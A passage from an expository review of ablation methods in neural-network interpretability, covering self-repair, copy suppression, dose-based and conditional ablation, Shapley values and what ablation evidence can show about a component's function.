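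The neurons responsible for repair change with the text, however. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes partly cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda therefore think anti-erasure only partly explains what MLP blocks do after an ablation.

Components also oppose earlier ones without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The reversal weakened when they scaled down the earlier layer's output and strengthened when they scaled it up. Any ablation in such a network is likely to remove some opposition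 along with the component. GPT-2 did not show this pattern between neighbouring layers, although some of its heads do oppose the name movers.

### Attention that moves to another copy

Self-repair can also happen inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that reads three positions. Its attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. Because the weights must add up to 1, removing the attention score for the first position moves its weight to the second, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes to 0 only after removing both scores, which moves all the attention to the third position.

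The components that make the head attend to the first position would therefore appear unimportant, as would those for the second. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot is fatal. Stopping only one soldier does not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would make it appear that neither contributed to the death.

Unlike the soldiers, backup name movers contribute relatively little until the name movers are removed. In Edin and colleagues' example, both positions supply the value in the intact network. In either case, ablating one component at a time has a small effect.

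### Larger models repair less of the same loss

The amount of repair can also differ between models that perform a task about equally well. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the IOI task in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated the heads that act as name movers, bringing the right name to the output. To make the models comparable, they set the ablation strength so that each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution.

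They then divided the compensation into three parts. The first comes from copy-suppression heads, which attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. The second comes from changes in all remaining heads and MLP blocks, and the third from normalisation. In the table, positive numbers in the three middle columns represent changes that offset the loss, and a negative drop means that the model favoured the right name more strongly after the ablation. For the last column, Gupta and colleagues held the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs.

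| Parameters | Direct contribution lost | Weaker suppression | Other heads and MLP blocks | Normalisation | Drop in logit difference | Drop with responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
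| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

Ablating the heads slightly raised the logit difference in the three smallest models. Judged by ordinary ablation alone, these heads would seem to do nothing useful, or even to interfere with the task. In the 12-billion-parameter model, ablation lowered the logit difference by about two-thirds of the heads' direct contribution. That contribution was similar in every model, so the difference in ablation effects came mainly from the rest of the network.

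The last column shows that the larger models also have protective responses. In the 12-billion-parameter model, preventing them increased the drop from 0.58 to 1.02. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the larger models' responses are spread over more heads and partly cancel out. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one head accounted for at least 90% of the attention heads' positive response, while reaching that share took 34 heads in the 12-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues have not tested whether cancellation explains the smaller net repair.

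The trend may not hold for other tasks. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss on factual prompts, while the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model restored about 32% on IOI. The two experiments also removed different kinds of components, so comparing these figures does not isolate the effect of the task. Researchers would have to measure repair separately for each model and behaviour.

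### Cases with little repair

Some behaviours seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that represent whether something is animate. The researchers removed these circuits from four models and repeated the search that had found them, but found no strong replacement in any model. Because the search looked for a compact circuit, it could have missed repair spread thinly over many connections. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that repair also seems to be absent for heads that attend to the previous token and for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence.

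Self-repair also seems weak in tabular foundation models, which are transformers that receive a table of labelled examples and predict the missing labels in a second table. In 2026, researchers replaced one layer at a time in four such models on 15 datasets and compared direct and total effects. The pattern expected from self-repair, a large direct effect with a small total effect, appeared in 11% of cases in one model and in 2% or fewer in the other three. Both effects were small much more often, in 16% to 78% of cases depending on the model.

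Earlier work on tabular models found that performance often drops just after a skipped layer and then recovers by the end of the network. This recovery could be self-repair, or it could come from later layers doing their usual work. Measuring the direct effect helps separate the two explanations, because a layer with almost no direct effect leaves little for later layers to restore. The test covered only binary classification, so it is fairly weak evidence about tabular models in general.

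Removing several blocks together from the MambaVision image classifiers did disproportionate damage, which Kousar and Zia describe as analogous to self-repair. They measured only total effects, so the same ambiguity remains. Other blocks may have responded to the loss, or they may already have been supplying similar information.

### How self-repair distorts rankings

Self-repair can change how components rank by total effect, because the total effect includes the rest of the network's response to the ablation. Suppose head *A* adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, and later components restore 90% of the loss when *A* is ablated. Component *B* adds a constant 0.5 that nothing replaces. Ablating *A* lowers the logit by 0.2 and ablating *B* lowers it by 0.5, so *B* ranks first, although *A* contributes four times as much in the intact network.

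Ranking components by their total effect under ablation favours those that nothing compensates for, and these may often be bottlenecks. Several heads in GPT-2 small can copy a name, so removing the main ones does little harm. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B act as a constant reference for later layers, and when researchers zeroed them, nothing compensated and the model collapsed. A large effect may therefore reflect the lack of a substitute as much as what the component itself does. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, searching for mechanisms by total effect would systematically miss some of the best candidates.

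Comparing a component's direct and total effects can reveal the simplest cases of self-repair. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, something downstream is compensating, so the small total effect is not evidence that the component is unimportant. But if both effects are small, the component may still matter. The heads that detect the repeated name in the IOI task work through later heads and add little to the logits themselves, so their direct effects are a poor measure of their importance. If another head compensated for their ablation, the comparison would not reveal it, because their direct effects are small anyway. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their measure covers only the repair of direct effects, and that other kinds of repair may work differently.

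They also give a reason to trust some rankings. To find a circuit, a researcher only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Losing even a large fraction of a measured effect will therefore seldom make an important component look unimportant. This argument works best on broad samples of text, where repair is usually partial. But researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks, and in the three smallest Pythia models the heads that supplied the right name had a total effect of the wrong sign, so no threshold for a harmful effect, however low, would have included them.

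## Whether compensation is switched on or already at work

Self-repair could happen in two ways. A later component may stay inactive until an earlier one is removed, then take over its function. Or it may counteract the earlier component all along, so that removing the earlier component also removes the counteracting effect. An ordinary ablation can give the same result in both cases, so a researcher may mistake a component that suppresses an answer for a backup that supplies it.

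Suppose component *A* adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit. The table shows the logit in two networks that differ only in a later component, *B*.

| Behaviour of *B* | Intact | *A* removed | *B* removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup: adds 1.5 only when *A* is missing | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Standing opponent: subtracts 1.5 whenever *A* is active | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

In both networks, *A* has a direct effect of 2.0, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5 because *B*'s contribution rises by 1.5. Removing *B* alone tells the networks apart, because it leaves the logit unchanged in the first and raises it by 1.5 in the second. Real models are harder to classify, because many components respond to an ablation at once and some fit neither description exactly.

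### A head that suppresses copying

The best-studied head that counteracts other components is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that it lowers the logit of the correct name in the IOI task, which seemed odd for a head in a circuit that finds the name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this as one case of something the head does on all kinds of text. After "All's fair in love and", some earlier components predict "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

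McDougall and colleagues first checked this account against the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. What remained preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for a large sample of web text.

Ablating the name movers leaves head 10.7 less to suppress, so copy suppression produces self-repair in the same way as anti-erasure, without any component taking over a lost function. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10.

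When the name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more, while the backup name movers attend to it less. Because backup heads copy what they attend to, the name movers' activity reduces their copying, and ablating the name movers increases it. The two groups also seem to respond to different signals, since removing the part of the name movers' output that points towards the right name's logit hardly changed what most backup heads contributed. The signal that limits the backup heads' copying is already present in the intact network, although these heads do not oppose the right answer.

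### Ablation as a dose

Deleting a component compares the intact network with only one other state, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on at some point or responds gradually as the intervention gets stronger. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore varies the strength of the intervention, and argues that compensation generally reflects a connection that is already active.

The researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They scored the models by the margin between the average logits of right and wrong answer words. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the margin.

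Suppose a core neuron has activation *a* on one prompt and *a*′ on its partner. Let *m* be the midpoint between them and Δ = *a*′ − *a*. Replacing the activation with *v* is then a dose of

λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

The neuron's original value is a dose of 1, the partner's value is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If the original activation is 6 and the partner's is 2, then *m* = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which goes beyond a full swap. If the dataset mean is 3, mean ablation is a dose of −0.5.

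On the partner prompt, the original value is 2 and Δ is +4, so zeroing the same neuron is a dose of +2. Zeroing thus reverses the neuron's signal on one prompt and exaggerates it on the other. The neuron then has the same value on both prompts and no longer distinguishes them, but the disturbance to later components is very different on each.

The dose also depends on how far apart the two activations are. If they were 4.1 and 3.9, replacing either with a mean of 3 would be a dose of size 10. In the experiments, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1. With resampling, the dose depends on which statement happens to be drawn, because a value from a statement with the same verdict changes little, while one from a statement with the opposite verdict is close to a full swap. The replacement value can therefore affect how much compensation a researcher sees, just as it affects the damage.

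To measure how a later component responds, the researchers held the core at a chosen dose. They then replaced the later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, computed with the core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive result, *E*, means that the component supports the right verdict. They propose that, for doses between −1 and 1,

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

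where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's dose, and the slope γ describes the response to the core.

If own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact network, so it opposes the right verdict. It contributes 1 at the midpoint and 1 + 3 = 4 after a full swap, so it now supports that verdict. Compensation has not switched on, because the same line describes the component's contribution at every dose.

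A component can also look dormant without being a switch. If own = 3 and γ = −3, it contributes 0 in the intact network, 3 at the midpoint and 6 after a full swap. A switch's contribution would instead stay flat until the core's signal had weakened past some threshold.

### How well the line fits

Using weights alone, the researchers selected later components whose output strongly promotes or suppresses words for truth or falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which the researchers call counterweights, and positive for 16, which reinforce the core. That ratio could be quite different among components selected another way.

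A reliable slope shows that a component responds to the core, but the response may not be linear. To check, the researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model, with a median error of 9% of a component's range. Adding a squared term reduced the squared error at these new points, relative to measurement noise, to about a sixth, but barely changed the slopes.

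The average response is therefore gradual and roughly linear. But each point averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements, so a component that switched on at a different dose for each pair could also produce a smooth average.

A component with a negative slope can still support the right verdict in the intact network. One attention direction in the Mistral model had own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083, so it contributed 0.219 to the right verdict in the intact network. Its contribution grew as the core's signal weakened, and the line gives 0.385 after a full swap. Some of the strongest counterweights did oppose the right verdict in the intact network. Summed over true and false statements, one Gemma neuron went from −2.1 in the intact model to +1.1 after a full swap. A Qwen neuron went from −5.7 to −1.0, and it supported the verdict only at doses outside the natural range.

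Two further results suggest that the slopes reflect the network rather than the method. The models showed similar responses before instruction tuning. Later components also tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights from the residual stream more closely matched the core's output direction, with rank correlations of 0.55–0.82. However, this match predicted a component's effect in the intact network about as well as it predicted the slope, so it is not specific evidence about compensation.

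*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, but this estimate comes from three neurons and partly reflects the kind of intervention. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream. These experiments instead swapped a neuron's value, and at large doses the stream grew longer on true statements in Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling by a positive factor also cannot turn opposition into support. The low estimate therefore does not show that normalisation is negligible in ordinary ablation, and the paper recommends controlling for it whenever researchers delete a component.

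The researchers also tested the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, compared with at most −0.127 among the backup name movers. Head 11.10 had a curved response because it received much of the core's signal through head 10.7. When they added head 10.7 to the core, the curve became nearly straight. The other two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response.

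The evidence covers one true-or-false task and one circuit. For the main task, the researchers looked only at components with readable outputs. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out the possibility that a component with no connection to the core in the intact network switches on after an ablation.

### Searching for components whose importance grows

*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from the opposite picture, in which ablation wakes a dormant backup. The researcher chooses a primary set of components, such as the three name movers, and ablates every other component twice, once with the primary set present and once with it removed. Each component's score is

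growth = size of its effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect with the primary set present

In the table at the start of this section, removing the dormant backup has no effect while *A* is present and lowers the logit by 1.5 once *A* is gone, so its growth is 1.5. Removing the standing opponent changes the logit by 1.5 while *A* is present and by nothing afterwards, so its growth is −1.5. The method ranks backups at the top and opponents at the bottom. (The actual score uses squared changes across the whole output distribution, which does not alter the logic.)

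Some search of this kind is necessary if a backup is perfectly dormant. The paper proves this with a network much like the first one in the table, in which the backup can replace everything the primary component supplied. Removing either the backup or a component with no connection to the output leaves the intact network's output unchanged, so any score based on ablating components one at a time in the intact network is the same for both.

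On the IOI task, the researchers tried to recover the eight backup heads, out of 141 candidates, that Wang and colleagues had identified. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
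| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

A score of 0.941 is less decisive than it sounds, because only eight of the candidates are backups, and only four of the top eight heads were among them. The comparison also favours the growth method, since Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers. The researchers therefore used attention and copying weights to define a second set of five weakly contributing heads without removing anything. Growth recovered these with a score of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ordinary ablation.

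The growth also depended on which heads the researchers removed. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in output. Removing the 16 best matches gave average scores of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This size-matched control shows that the backups compensate for losing the name movers in particular.

Adding the top eight heads to a circuit made it more complete in the sense Wang and colleagues had proposed. The researchers compared how removing the name movers affected the logit difference in the full model and in the circuit. The gap between the two responses fell from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18. But removing the heads chosen this way changed the output very differently from removing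 the known backups. A circuit can therefore match the size of the full model's response even when it contains the wrong components.

Evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The researchers compared growth with a direct measure of repair, the further loss when they stopped a component from responding. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of head, the two measures agreed in direction 11 times, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding high-growth heads completed a circuit better than adding random heads, but it beat adding the next most likely heads of the right type in only five.

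### Whether the two papers conflict

The two 2026 papers disagree more about how to describe backup heads than about how these heads behave. The eight backups that *Conditional Co-Ablation* calls dormant already contribute to the logit difference in the intact network. The paper's experiment on partial removal also supports a gradual response. The researchers scaled down the name movers' output in steps and measured how much the logit difference fell when they then removed a backup.

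| Share of name movers' output removed | Average effect of removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

Each step adds 0.014 or 0.015, so the increase is almost exactly linear. The average backup head therefore already helps a little before the name movers fail, and helps more in proportion to what is missing. These figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so here too there could be switches in individual cases.

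Such a head is already at work, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues, but it supports the answer throughout, as a backup would, so neither of the explanations at the start of this section fits it. A negative slope can come from either this kind of helper or a real opponent such as head 10.7, so the negative slopes of all seven IOI heads do not show that all seven oppose the right name.

The papers' results seem to conflict on head 10.6. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when researchers removed the three name movers, but it had no reliable slope when others varied the dose of a swap in two of them. This may be because a swap replaces one name's signal with another's, so the name movers still send a name at every dose. A backup that responds to the absence of any name would react to removal but not to a swap. The conflict may also come from how the slopes were measured, because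 a variant of the dose analysis found reliable slopes for all ten heads.

Both kinds of compensation can occur in one model. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads that supply the right name, one after another. Copy suppression almost vanished, while the contribution of the backup heads grew. When they cut only the direct connection from those ten heads to the backups, the backups' contribution hardly changed, so the signal that activates the backups must travel at least partly through other components.

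The difference affects how to interpret a later component's response to an ablation. If a suppressing head's contribution rises, that is no evidence that the head can do the missing component's job. A rise in a backup head's contribution is better evidence, provided that researchers also find from the head's attention and weights that it copies the right name.

### Removing components in combination

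Growth is a special case of measuring what a component adds when various others are missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested this approach on a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network's average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play.

Removing neuron 0 hardly affected the score. Yet cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, even though removing the whole neuron also removes that connection. Perhaps the neuron sent misleading signals once it lost the connection, and removing it entirely stopped those signals. Removing neurons one at a time would not have revealed neuron 0's importance.

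Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed neurons in many combinations and calculated each neuron's Shapley value. If all the neurons are removed and then restored one at a time, a neuron's Shapley value is the change in the network's score when that neuron returns, averaged over all possible orders of restoration. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

The method distinguishes the two networks from the start of this section. In both, *A* adds 2.0 to the logit if it returns before *B* and 0.5 if it returns after, so its Shapley value is (2.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. In the first network, *B* is a dormant backup that adds 1.5 if it returns first and nothing if it returns second, so its value is 0.75. In the second, *B* is a standing opponent that adds nothing if it returns first and subtracts 1.5 if it returns second, so its value is −0.75. The values always add up to the difference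 between the intact network's score and its score with everything removed, which is 2.0 for the first network and 0.5 for the second.

Shapley values credit *A* in both cases and give the backup and the opponent opposite signs. But they do not show what each component does in the intact network. If the backup could replace all of *A*'s contribution, *A* and the backup would each have a value of 1.0, even though the backup contributes nothing while *A* is present.

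The number of ablations needed rises steeply with the number of components, because *N* components can be present or absent in 2ᴺ combinations. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead sampled 1,000 random orders of components. Sampling that many for GPT-2 small's heads would still require about 144,000 different ablations, whereas measuring growth for the IOI backups took 283 ablations.

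Most of the sampled combinations would also leave out a large share of the network. These states are likely to be unnatural, so a component's average effect across them may be a poor guide to what it does in the intact network. Measuring how much a component's effect grows after a single primary set is removed keeps the network much closer to its normal state, but the researcher must already know which components belong to that set.

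## How strongly ablation sensitivity supports a claim about function

Misleading replacement values and fragile positions can exaggerate an ablation effect, and self-repair can hide one. Researchers still have good reasons to use ablation, but how much it supports depends on what they claim. Suppose that a chat model refuses harmful requests, and that replacing one component makes it comply. A researcher might draw any of four conclusions:

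| Claim | Example | Support from a large ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The model's refusals depend on this component | Direct, for the prompts and replacement values tested |
| Location | The information that leads to refusal is in this component | Partial, because an enabling condition has the same effect without carrying that information |
| Function | This component detects harmful requests | Weak, because a relay or an enabling condition has the same effect |
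| Control | Adjusting this component is a good way to change refusals | Direct for removing the component, weak for any other change |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also uses refusal as its main example and reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that an intervention can show that changing an activation changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new prompts designed to get around refusals.

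### The case for ablation

The main argument for ablation is that it intervenes on the network, while many other methods only find correlations. A common alternative is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

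Ablation can overturn a conclusion based on correlation. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron in a text-prediction network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Other researchers later ablated this "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could label sentiment almost as well without it.

Leavitt and Morcos are more cautious about ablation than the phrase "gold standard" implies, though McGrath and colleagues attribute the phrase to them. On their scale from very weak to strong, the hypothesis that ablating neurons selective for some feature will lower a network's accuracy is "average". Their strong version predicts which inputs accuracy will fall on and by how much. For example, ablating a neuron that responds to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, that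 the network relies on combinations of neurons, and the result that would favour it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to more recent work and finds that causal methods seem to meet it better than others, though their hypotheses are only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

Ablation in a network also avoids a problem with studies of brain damage. A stroke often destroys irrelevant tissue along with the tissue whose loss causes a symptom. Seghier and Price (2023) explain in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* that damage to the irrelevant tissue can then correlate with the symptom across patients. A researcher studying a network can replace one head's output and leave its neighbours intact.

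Seghier and Price also quote Grobstein's conclusion from earlier lesion research that a lesion can prove that a circuit is adequate for a behaviour but not that it is necessary. If the behaviour survives, the remaining circuit must be able to produce it. This inference is especially secure in a network with frozen weights, which cannot relearn the task. If a model keeps its accuracy without a head, the other components can achieve that accuracy on those inputs, whether or not the head contributed to it before the ablation.

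To make a model smaller, a researcher only needs to know how removing a component affects performance. Mason Kadem and Rong Zheng, who defend head ablation in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that researchers can remove heads without knowing what they compute, as long as performance stays acceptable. But an ablation result predicts only the effect of the removal they tested. Removing several heads together can do more harm than the separate results suggest, and Kadem and Zheng acknowledge that a head can be essential on one dataset and redundant on another.

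They also argue that ablation gives faithful explanations. They adopt criteria under which an explanation is faithful if removing the components it identifies as important does substantial damage and removing the others does little. Ablation measures this damage, so it meets the standard almost by definition. McGrath and colleagues similarly remark that damage under ablation seems a reasonable definition of importance, then show how much this damage can differ from a component's direct contribution.

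These arguments show that a component is important, but they don't establish what it does. Kadem and Zheng conclude that "Intervention reveals function", yet they concede that when one head does several jobs, ablation shows that the head matters but not what it does. This concession is better supported than their conclusion, and it also applies to heads with a single job.

### The case against, and a reply

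The most serious objection is that components with different functions can have the same ablation effect. Joshi and colleagues describe this using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will show which one it is, but looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up will not. In the toy network that multiplies two inputs, the unit *v*, which computes the product, and the relay *r*, which copies it, form an equivalence class under zero, mean and resample ablation.

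The usual remedy is to test for sufficiency as well as necessity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a component necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test sufficiency with a stimulation experiment, in which they record the component's activation on an input that contains the relevant information and insert it into a run on an input that lacks that information. But both the relay *r* and *v* pass the two tests. The name movers in GPT-2 small fail the necessity test because backup heads compensate when they are removed.

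Defenders of ablation can reply that the objection applies to a single ablation, and that a planned series can decide between hypotheses. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice. Before a mouse moves, neurons on both sides of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, and its activity quickly recovered once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. The two sides must therefore be partly redundant, with each able to restore the other. Silencing only one side could not have established this. The experiment is a good counterexample to the claim that ablation reveals nothing about organisation, though it doesn't show what either side computes.

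Critics also question whether ablation can rule components out. Researchers often use a probe to find a direction, remove that direction from the activations, and treat a small drop in accuracy as evidence that the network does not use the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after the removal, and it matched the original probe's accuracy in every case. The information was still in the activations, so the size of the drop could not show whether the network needed it.

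Jiang then removed the information more thoroughly, by repeatedly fitting a linear probe and deleting the information it detected, and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. Most of the task performance turned out to depend on representations that had seemed irrelevant. Information stored in a nonlinear form could still survive this procedure. Replacing a head's whole output with a constant removes the information from that output in any form, but the same information may remain elsewhere in the residual stream.

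### The dispute in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each side has right. Suppose that a researcher picks a component at random and, before testing it, gives it a 5% chance of being a mechanism for some behaviour, a 10% chance of being a bottleneck and an 85% chance of being irrelevant. Suppose also that ablation has a large effect with probability 0.8 for a mechanism, 0.8 for a bottleneck and 0.02 for an irrelevant component. (All of these numbers are invented.) If the effect is large, the researcher multiplies each prior probability by the probability of that result:

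- mechanism: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.040
- bottleneck: 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.080
- irrelevant: 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.017

The products add up to 0.137. Dividing each by this total gives a probability of about 29% for a mechanism, 58% for a bottleneck and 12% for an irrelevant component.

The ablation was informative, since it made irrelevance unlikely and raised the probability of a mechanism almost sixfold. But the component is still twice as likely to be a bottleneck as a mechanism, just as it was before the test:

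odds after = odds before × P(large effect | mechanism) / P(large effect | bottleneck) = 1/2 × 0.8/0.8 = 1/2

Repeating the ablation on more prompts could make it even less likely that the component is irrelevant. But it would change the odds that the component is a mechanism rather than a bottleneck only if mechanisms and bottlenecks responded differently.

The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

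| Assumption | P(large effect): mechanism, bottleneck, irrelevant | Probability after a large effect: mechanism, bottleneck, irrelevant | Odds of mechanism to bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.8, 0.8, 0.02 | 29%, 58%, 12% | 1 to 2 |
| Mean ablation spares half of the bottlenecks | 0.8, 0.4, 0.02 | 41%, 41%, 18% | 1 to 1 |
| Half of the mechanisms have backups | 0.4, 0.8, 0.02 | 17%, 68%, 15% | 1 to 4 |
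| Any disturbance often does damage | 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 11%, 21%, 68% | 1 to 2 |

In the second row, half of the bottlenecks are enabling conditions like *g*, whose constant contribution mean ablation preserves. The other half are relays, and mean ablation affects relays and mechanisms alike, so the odds improve only to 1 to 1.

The third row describes a network in which self-repair protects mechanisms more often than bottlenecks. A large effect still raises the probability that the component is a mechanism, because the component is then much less likely to be irrelevant. But the effect favours a bottleneck over a mechanism by two to one. Nobody has measured how often each kind of component has a backup, so we don't know which row best describes real networks.

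Self-repair also weakens the inference from a small effect to the absence of a mechanism. In the original example, a small effect lowers the probability of a mechanism from 5% to 1.2%. If half of the mechanisms have backups, the probability falls only to 3.4%, so a small effect is a poor reason to stop investigating.

A test can change the odds by more only if mechanisms and bottlenecks are expected to give different results. Leavitt and Morcos's strong hypothesis partly meets this condition, because ablating a component that merely keeps the network running should not affect performance on round objects in particular. But ablating a relay that passes on a curve detector's output should, so even this prediction would not separate mechanisms from bottlenecks.

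The calculation also shows that ablation is useful for narrowing a search. Suppose that a second test gives a positive result for 90% of mechanisms and 10% of other components, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the ablation. After a large ablation effect, a positive result on the second test raises the probability that the component is a mechanism from 29% to 79%. Without the ablation, the same result would raise that probability from 5% to only 32%.

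### What an ablation study tests in causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction leads to a similar conclusion without any probabilities. It asks when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated network. Roughly, the simple model is correct if every intervention on it gives the same result as the matching intervention on the network. *Causal Abstraction* shows that the simple model behind an ablation study needs only three variables:

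- *X*, the input;
- *Z*, which is 0 when the component runs normally and 1 when the researcher has ablated it;
- *Y*, the output, which is the network's usual output on *X* if *Z* = 0 and some specified degraded behaviour if *Z* = 1.

In this causal model, the input *X* and the ablation *Z* both affect the output *Y*, but *X* does not affect *Z* because the researcher decides whether to ablate the component regardless of the input. The model therefore cannot represent what the component computes from its input.

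For the toy network under zero ablation, the model is

*Y* = *x*₁ · *x*₂ if *Z* = 0, and *Y* = 0 if *Z* = 1.

This model describes the network perfectly whether *Z* stands for zeroing the unit that multiplies, the relay or the always-on unit. It makes the same predictions for all three, so no ablation result could favour one of them. A model of what *v* does would need a variable with the values +1 and −1, and a rule for computing it from *x*₁ and *x*₂. *Causal Abstraction* therefore concludes that ablation studies test whether a network uses a concept and "do not characterize how that concept is used".

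Although ablation only switches a component on or off, a study can predict the degraded behaviour as specifically as the researcher likes. For the heads involved in off-by-one addition, it could predict that the model will give the ordinary sum when they are ablated, which is much less likely to happen by accident than a fall in accuracy. But the prediction would also hold if the heads only relayed the instruction to add one.

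Tests of whole circuits have the same structure. Here *Z* is whether the researcher has cut every connection outside the circuit, and the prediction is that the behaviour survives. If it does, the test shows that the remaining connections are enough to produce the behaviour, but not what each of them does.

### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. It used causal tracing, which works in the opposite direction from ablation. Causal tracing damages the input and then repairs one part of the network. In the paper's example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original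 activations of a few layers at one token and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

Earlier researchers had used average tracing results to decide which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues instead compared tracing and editing fact by fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, they traced the MLP blocks in groups of five layers. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one MLP block so that the model would give a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They repeated this at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

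Tracing effects barely predicted edit success, though the two should have been positively correlated if editing worked best where a fact was stored. At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

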